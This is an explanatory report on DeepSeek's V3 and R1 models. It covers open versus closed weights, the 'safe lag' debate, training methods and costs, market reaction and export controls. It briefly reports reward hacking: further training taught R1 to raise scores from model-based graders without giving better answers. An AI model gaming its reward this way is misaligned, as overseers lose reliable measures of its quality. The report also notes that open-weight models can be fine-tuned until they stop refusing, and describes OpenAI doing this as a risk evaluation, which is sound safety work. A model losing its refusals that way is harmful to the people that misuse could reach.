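# How DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap between open and closed AI models, and how the AI world reacted

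## DeepSeek, open weights and the idea of a safe lag

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two large language models, V3 and R1, and let anyone download them. R1 came close to the best reasoning model then offered by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Estimates from the year before had put downloadable models one to two years behind the best commercial ones, and some people working on AI policy thought that lag offered some safety. They expected a dangerous new ability to appear first in a model whose owner could still switch it off, which would leave time to prepare before everyone had it.

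### Open-weight and closed models

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study it and change it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed models keep them private and let outsiders use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

The more familiar term "open source" is less precise. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, apply it to models whose architecture and weights are freely available. The Open Source Initiative, which has usually set the software industry's standard for the term, also asks for the training data and code, which Meta does not publish for its Llama models, as TIME reported in November 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts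 a model as open if its weights alone are available, on the grounds that many of the risks begin when the developer gives up exclusive control of them.

A developer cannot take back weights after publishing them, because every download is a complete working copy on somebody else's machine that the developer cannot delete or monitor. With a closed model, the developer can cut a customer off. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company pointed out that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems.

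Safeguards have the same weakness. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and a downloaded model comes without the filters that a company runs around its closed model. The remaining control is the licence, and Meta's terms for Llama forbid military use. Yet in the week before TIME's article, Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model, and Meta could not take the model back.

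Open weights also have benefits, so few people wanted to ban them outright. Academics can study a model's internals, organisations with sensitive data can run it without sending anything out, and small companies can build on a model they could never afford to train. A safe lag appealed to people partly because it seemed to preserve most of these benefits.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that he had earlier co-founded and that uses machine learning to trade, owns and funds the company. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) described open models, including its own, as trying to close the gap with closed ones, and said it used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. From October 2022, US export controls restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, defined by their computing speed combined with the speed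 at which they exchange data. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese buyers with slower data exchange, which kept it within the limits until the US tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek used the H800 because it could not legally buy the faster H100.

R1 had to match OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Earlier chatbots mostly answered immediately, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of thought first, with false starts and corrections. This greatly improved its results in mathematics, science and programming.

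OpenAI had by then lost most of its lead in other respects. Fortune (2024), in an article on that year's *State of AI* report, listed Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, among several that had equalled or narrowly beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o on some benchmarks (standard tests of ability). OpenAI still led on reasoning because of o1. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems.

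The main dates are these:

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1.
- Late December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3, a general-purpose model, with open weights.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that it built on V3. The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell it, and train other models on its outputs.
- 27 January 2025: US technology shares fall sharply as investors react to DeepSeek.

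DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview came out, and by then OpenAI had announced a successor, o3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter issue published the day after R1's release, judged that o3, though not yet generally available, probably kept OpenAI technically ahead. The issue also noted that DeepSeek had described its training methods but had not given details of its data. R1 is therefore open-weight but not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

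### The lag that people observed

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The gap is the difference in capability between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A safe lag is long enough for people to test a new capability in closed models, and prepare for it, before open-weight models have it.

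People have meant two different things by a "safe lag", and they often confuse the two. Open-weight models may trail closed ones simply because their developers have less money and skill, in which case society gets the delay without anyone having to arrange it. Or open developers may hold back on purpose, by choice or because a rule requires it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a lag should appear without anyone planning it. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same spending on computing power for training buys better performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More developers can therefore afford any given level of performance, while the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before. The biggest spenders reach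 each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and other developers follow once they can afford it.

The lag in this model shrinks if performance nears a ceiling, and it grows if the leaders raise their budgets faster than everyone else or keep their methods secret. An important exception for open weights is that a big spender can publish its own AI model, and then nobody else has to pay for training.

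Pilz and colleagues thought protection would depend on how much time passed between a leading developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious or careless users gaining access to it. Governments could use that time to assess risks, and leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. They were less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to make.

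Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), from an agency of the US Department of Commerce, drew on 332 public comments, a few of which estimated the lag. MIRI (2024), a Californian institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, pointed out that Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, looked competitive with GPT-3.5 from March 2022. That suggested a lag of about two years, "at least naively". The Center for AI Policy, in a comment that NTIA quotes, put it at around a year and a half.

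Epoch AI tried to measure the lag more systematically in November 2024. Its researchers examined the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models from 2018 onward. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The lag varied widely by task, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the report's range as roughly 5 to 22 months.

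The Llama case shows how much the estimated lag depends on the comparison chosen. Llama 3.1 405B came out only about ten weeks after GPT-4o, and Fortune reported that the two performed equally well on some benchmarks. Someone who looked only at those tests would have estimated a lag of a couple of months.

Epoch's report also said that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper on open-sourcing, was by then director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos. She argued in the same TIME article that if the gap kept widening, people concerned with frontier safety would not have to worry so much about open models, because anything alarming would happen first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, she said, they would have to think much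 harder about whether, how and when to regulate the development of open models, where there is no central body to regulate.

Forecasts differed on how far open models would lag behind closed ones. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. It has since measured an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026.

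### The lag as a policy

OpenAI set a precedent for a deliberate lag with its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI did not know whether people would use it for things like phishing emails, so it first released only a small version. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It then released progressively larger versions, and when it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights.

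That delay applied to one developer's own model. By 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was suggesting a delay measured against the closed frontier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had asked supporters of open release how they would stop bad actors from repurposing the models, and admitted that he had no answer himself. He suggested one in August 2024, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*. He thought openness was fine for the systems of the day but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems acted more independently. At that point, he suggested, perhaps labs should open only models that were about a year behind the frontier. He expected DeepMind to take this approach, and Google's open-weight Gemma models already came close to it.

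Hassabis proposes a fixed interval that a company adopts voluntarily. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum essay from around November 2023, had already sketched a rule. It starts from an imaginary world in which the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one, and the closed model is used throughout the economy, where it catches any harm the weaker model could do. To bring this about, the essay borrows a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the affected parties privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Google allowed 90 days for SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function.

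Applied to AI, the procedure would begin before an open release, when evaluators look for serious new harms that the model would make possible. They would use all the tools its future users will have, including further training and access to the best closed models, and disclose what they find. The developer and others would then strengthen society's defences, for instance by making DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, and the release would go ahead only when those defences were in place. Unlike the security researcher, the developer could not set a deadline, so the model would stay closed for ten years if the fix took that long, and permanently if there were no fix.

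The essay's author endorsed all this only about halfway, mainly because they doubted that evaluators could anticipate every harm, and conceded that the rule would amount to a ban if society could not build the defences in time. One reader replied that it would be a ban in any case, because the list of possible harms is endless and nobody else would have much reason to do the repairs or certify that they were done.

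OpenAI used a milder form of the same analogy in its 2024 comment. It suggested that if tests showed a model posed severe risks, the developer might notify infrastructure providers or limit access for a while, giving others the time and motive to prepare. The US government's NTIA listed compulsory staged release as a possible restriction but recommended against any restrictions for the time being, because the evidence did not yet justify them. It also advised the government to track how far open models lagged behind leading proprietary ones.

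### Three assumptions

Whether the lag is an accident or a policy, it protects people only under three conditions.

1. The lag is long enough. Evaluators have to find the capability, and somebody has to build the defence, before an open-weight model catches up. Ninety days may do for a flaw in software, while protection against a new pathogen could take years.
2. Every capable open developer trails, or can be made to trail. A single company that publishes a frontier model ends the delay for everybody, wherever the company is and whatever its competitors have agreed to.
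3. Someone uses the time. Governments, AI companies and the operators of things like power grids and DNA-synthesis services have to test, share what they learn and make repairs while the capability is still behind a closed interface.

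## How V3 and R1 were trained, what they could do and what they cost

How quickly open models catch up with closed ones depends partly on how much it costs to do so. DeepSeek made R1 in two stages. It first trained V3's base model to predict text, which took almost two months and most of the money. It then used reinforcement learning to turn that base model into one that reasons at length. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

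### How V3 saved computing power

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek split this second part into 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, runs the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Epoch AI counts 653 billion parameters in these selectable experts. For each token, the model uses one in 32 of these experts, with about 20 billion parameters,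 plus roughly 17 billion parameters that all tokens share.

This reduces computation but not memory use, because anyone who runs the model still has to load all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's sample instructions for R1 assume 16 H800 chips.

If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised this imbalance during training, which could make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the selection, lowering it after each training step if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused. In trials on two smaller models, this did better than the penalty on most benchmarks.

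V3 also needs less memory for earlier text. While a model writes, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. In the standard design, each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so all the heads together would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. With multi-head latent attention, V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all heads. It stores 64 more numbers for information about position. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that this cuts memory per token and layer from 65,536 bytes to 1,152, a 57-fold saving.

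That comparison overstates V3's advantage, because its rivals already used designs in which several heads share keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on hardware, puts the memory needed for keys and values across all layers at 70 KB per token for V3, 327 KB for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, this comes to about 9 GB for V3 and 66 GB for Llama. The saving is especially useful in a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers. However, V3's design requires extra arithmetic when the text is long.

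The third way DeepSeek made training more efficient was to use fewer bits per number. It did most of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits instead of the conventional 16, which in theory doubles the speed. Storing weights in 8 bits also halves the memory they take up. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can spoil the precision of all the values scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore rescaled numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive operations, including attention, in higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

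The H800's slow data exchange remained a problem, since a token's experts usually sit on different chips. Epoch AI estimated that delivering tokens to their experts could have taken more than 11 days if all the data had travelled over the links between machines, and training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved.

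DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each trillion took 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 H800 GPUs, so all 14.8 trillion took about 55 days.

### R1-Zero: reasoning by trial and error

DeepSeek next took V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning to it without first showing it examples of good reasoning. It named the result R1-Zero. The method, group relative policy optimization, is set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that DeepSeek has since revised, so that some figures differ from those of January 2025. One training step runs as follows:

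1. The model writes 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning, to each of 32 questions.
2. Fixed rules score the answers. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known solution; in programming, it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
3. A formula turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the others to the same question: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
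4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The method limits how much credit a single update can give for changing an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the 16 answers were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question gets more weight.

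If all 16 answers get the same score, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a later open-source training system, explains that this happens more often as the model improves and gets every answer in a group right. That system discards such questions and draws new ones until the batch is full.

The base model matters because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never finds a correct answer. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on its main mathematics test. The company saw large gains only after it moved to bigger models.

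Comparing answers within a group also saves money. With the older standard method, proximal policy optimization, the developer also has to train and store a second network, about the same size as the model, to predict the reward. The group's average reward replaces that prediction, so the developer doesn't need the second network.

During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. Both scores and length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

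R1-Zero's reasoning built on V3's pretraining text, which was rich in mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies adding any on purpose. OpenAI has separately accused it of deliberate copying. To check whether the training method needed o1's reasoning to imitate, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's reasoning, at least for a model already specialised in mathematics.

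### From R1-Zero to R1 and its small copies

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, based on correct R1-Zero solutions that human annotators and V3 had rewritten in a more natural style. The new model lost some ability and scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%.

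DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which it kept only the improved model's correct solutions. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on all the examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

No simple rule can score an essay, so DeepSeek used scores from other models as the reward. It did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training longer on these scores taught the model to raise them without giving better answers.

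The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, and did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The later training stages mainly made the model more useful. On Aider, a code-editing test, its score rose from 12.2% to 53.3%.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released those too. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. So once a strong reasoning model exists, training on its written solutions can be cheaper and more effective than repeating the process that produced it. Epoch AI thought this was a likely reason OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought secret.

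### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It had trouble accessing OpenAI's API from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | What it measures | R1 (%) | o1-1217 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
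| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |

The two companies ran their tests separately, so the differences of less than a point on AIME and SWE-bench are best read as ties. The 17-point difference on SimpleQA is too large for that. R1 had matched o1 where answers are easy to check and training had concentrated, but its factual knowledge was clearly weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chatbot from the American company Anthropic, narrowly beat both reasoning models on SWE-bench with 50.8%. DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because testing each attempt takes so long.

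Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek reported for both R1 and o1, and found o1 ahead on six. Two of the 11 are from the programming contest site Codeforces, a percentile and a rating. If Codeforces is counted once, each model leads on five. Epoch still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish the benchmarks that suit them.

AIME 2025 was a fairer comparison because its questions appeared only after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 80%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 15. R1's result on the earlier test was therefore not mainly due to having seen the questions before.

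At launch, R1 cost $2.2 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed this difference mostly to profit margins, with OpenAI charging a large markup and DeepSeek selling at close to cost. The price ratio is therefore a poor guide to the models' relative efficiency.

### What the training runs cost

DeepSeek published V3's training time in December 2024 and estimated the cost by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It released the same figures for R1 only later, in the revised paper and in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

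| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

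The V3 total covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The R1 figures also exclude preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using a different type of chip.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's cost. Epoch AI checked the figure using a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that means 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. At their theoretical top speed, 2,048 H800s could do more than four times as many in 55 days, so DeepSeek's chips needed to average only about 23% of that speed. Epoch found this unimpressive and called the reported cost "if anything high" for such a model. The check relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, which outsiders cannot verify, although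 they can count the parameters in the published weights.

In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million, a little over three times the figure DeepSeek later published. The estimate was close given how little information Epoch had, but this was partly luck. Epoch assumed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers, while DeepSeek used only 512 answers per step. Epoch had flagged this assumption as its largest source of uncertainty. The actual cost was not lower by nearly as much as the number of answers, so each answer must have taken far more chip time than Epoch expected, either because the answers were longer or because the chips ran less efficiently.

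### Whether V3 beat the cost trend

Many people compared V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American AI companies were spending, which alarmed investors. Dario Amodei rejected the comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. As head of Anthropic, he competes with DeepSeek, but he also knew what a comparable American model had cost. He put the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's".

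He argued that V3 only followed the usual fall in training costs, which he guessed to be about fourfold a year for a given quality. By then, he concluded, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost three to four times less. He argued that V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, and that this difference was worth another factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two, he expected the normal trend to produce a model about eight times cheaper, and he judged V3 to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

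His figure of eight is the top of his own range, which starts at six (3 × 2). He also seems to have measured the time up to his essay, which came 9 to 12 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, but DeepSeek trained V3 only 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold per year, a model becomes 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper in 7 to 10 months, or 4.5 to 6.3 times with the extra factor of two. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, which fits "a few $10M's" well. V3 was slightly ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $40 million, and slightly behind if it cost $20 million.

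The factor of two is harder to defend, because Amodei gave no measurement for it. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 90.2% to 78.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems and lost by 42.0% to 50.8% on SWE-bench. If the two models were considered equal, the factor would not apply and V3 would be ahead of the trend. V3 would also be ahead if the trend were slower, and the fourfold rate is itself a guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated the gain from better algorithms alone at 1.68 times a year.

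His main point survives these doubts. V3 probably cost several times less than a comparable American model, and nowhere near hundreds of times less.

Amodei considered R1 less interesting than V3. He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong pretrained model could produce something like o1. He expected this to end as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported fits his view that this stage was still cheap.

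### What DeepSeek spent as a company

A training run accounts for only part of an AI company's spending. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the faster H100s, and had ordered many H20s, another chip that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, its parent fund, and they use them for trading, research, and training and running models. SemiAnalysis estimated the servers' cost at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million.

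TechSpot reported that the same analysis showed around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes all three types, and presented the $1.6 billion as the true cost behind DeepSeek's $5.576 million. But the $1.6 billion covers a fleet that can train many models and serve customers for years, while the $5.576 million is the notional rent for 2,048 chips over less than two months.

Amodei also used the reported figure of 50,000 chips, but warned that it might be wrong. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many, which would make DeepSeek's total spending "not vastly different" from theirs. On these estimates, DeepSeek had 10 to 25 times as many chips as it used for V3's final run. Another developer could use the published methods to repeat that run without paying for all the research behind it,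 but would have to assemble its own training data.

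## How markets, AI companies and governments reacted

Investors reacted first. They were frightened by the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported for V3's final training run, which many people mistook for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

### The market fall and what came after

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. The Edge Singapore's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, a Bloomberg report, put Nvidia's loss in market value at $589 billion, more than double the previous one-day record. Other counts reach $593 billion.

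Shares in power companies fell even further than Nvidia's. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that Constellation Energy lost 20% and Vistra more than a quarter. Both had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of electricity. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at a wealth management firm, told Reuters that if DeepSeek's results were real, AI might need fewer chips, fewer data centres and less power.

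A comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* seemed to support him. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, or 11 times as many. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, made the saving in computing sound even larger by writing that R1 could run on a laptop, which is true only of its small distilled versions.

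People who thought the market was wrong had three separate arguments.

- Amodei argued that AI companies spend any saving on training a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much more to them.
- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient use of a resource can raise total consumption. Suppose the computing needed for one answer falls to a tenth. If customers then want five times as many answers, they need half as many chips as before. If they want twenty times as many, they need twice as many chips.
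- Nvidia pointed out that reasoning models also need a lot of chips after training, to write out their long chains of thought.

Nvidia's sales have since grown, as these critics expected. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua, with about 93% coming from data centres. The forecast of falling demand was wrong, at least for these two years. But the revenue figures don't show which of the three arguments was right, or whether cheaper AI caused any of the growth. Meta had announced plans three days before the fall to invest up to $65 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and its partners had just announced a $100 billion data-centre venture, so they might have spent the money even if AI had not become cheaper.

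Investors changed their minds fairly quickly. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The timing of the fall is odd, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure with V3 in December. Amodei wrote that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago". He suspected that R1 attracted more attention because users could watch it reason, while OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. The timing is consistent with publicity having caused the fall. Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable company in the week R1 came out. DeepSeek's free app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart over the weekend, and the shares fell on Monday.

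R1 did give investors some new information, though. V3 resembled American chatbots that were already several months old, while R1 came close to o1, the product that still set OpenAI apart. Investors then had better reason to doubt that heavy spending bought a lasting lead.

### OpenAI and Meta on open models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that Monday night. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes him praising R1, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and promising much better models from OpenAI. Like critics of the sell-off, he said computing power mattered more than ever.

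Altman went further on 31 January, when a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that some colleagues disagreed and it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session, he said he expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

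Altman announced an open-weight model in March 2025 and postponed it in July, citing safety. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model performs almost as well on core reasoning tests as o4-mini, a small closed model released less than four months earlier. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB chip. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, its new best model, and kept the weights private.

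Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, until the model stopped refusing. OpenAI then tested how dangerous the result was. The altered versions did not reach "high" capability under the company's own safety framework. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method. This process comes close to the evaluation that *Thoughts on open source AI* proposed in 2023, although OpenAI set the threshold and made the final decision itself.

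Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had welcomed R1 before the market fell. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced his post on 24 January. LeCun wrote that people who thought China was overtaking the US were misreading the event, and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He said DeepSeek had built on published work such as Meta's Llama models and its PyTorch software, and now everyone could build on DeepSeek's. He was right that DeepSeek had used others' work, but "surpassing" was too strong, because R1 only roughly matched o1 in mathematics and was well behind it in factual knowledge.

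Meta then became less open. It put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new AI laboratory in 2025, and LeCun left later that year. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026, though Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta hoped to open later versions. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day warning against a future in which a few companies or governments control the most advanced AI.

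In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, a few days after launching the more capable Muse Wonder as a closed model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, but ranked it behind two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open's licence is much stricter than R1's. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement.

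OpenAI and Meta now both sell their best models and give away weaker ones. This resembles the deliberate lag that Hassabis had suggested, but commercial motives may explain it just as well as safety concerns, and neither company has promised to keep the lag at any particular length.

### Whether R1 discredited export controls

Critics of the US chip rules took R1 as proof that the rules had failed or even backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in the *Financial Times* that China's gains in efficiency were a direct response to the restrictions, which left Chinese engineers short of advanced chips and forced them to get more out of the ones they had.

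Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. His argument runs as follows:

1. Efficient methods don't make chips less valuable. A company with good methods and many chips will train a better model than one with good methods alone.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected it in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China will have them only if it can buy or smuggle them.
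4. Smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.
5. Well-enforced controls could therefore decide whether China has such AI at the same time as the US. If it did, he feared, it might pull ahead militarily by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

On this view, R1 is weak evidence about whether the controls work, because they were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek probably received its H800s while they were still legal. Amodei thought the company had very likely obtained some smuggled chips as well, while Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules.

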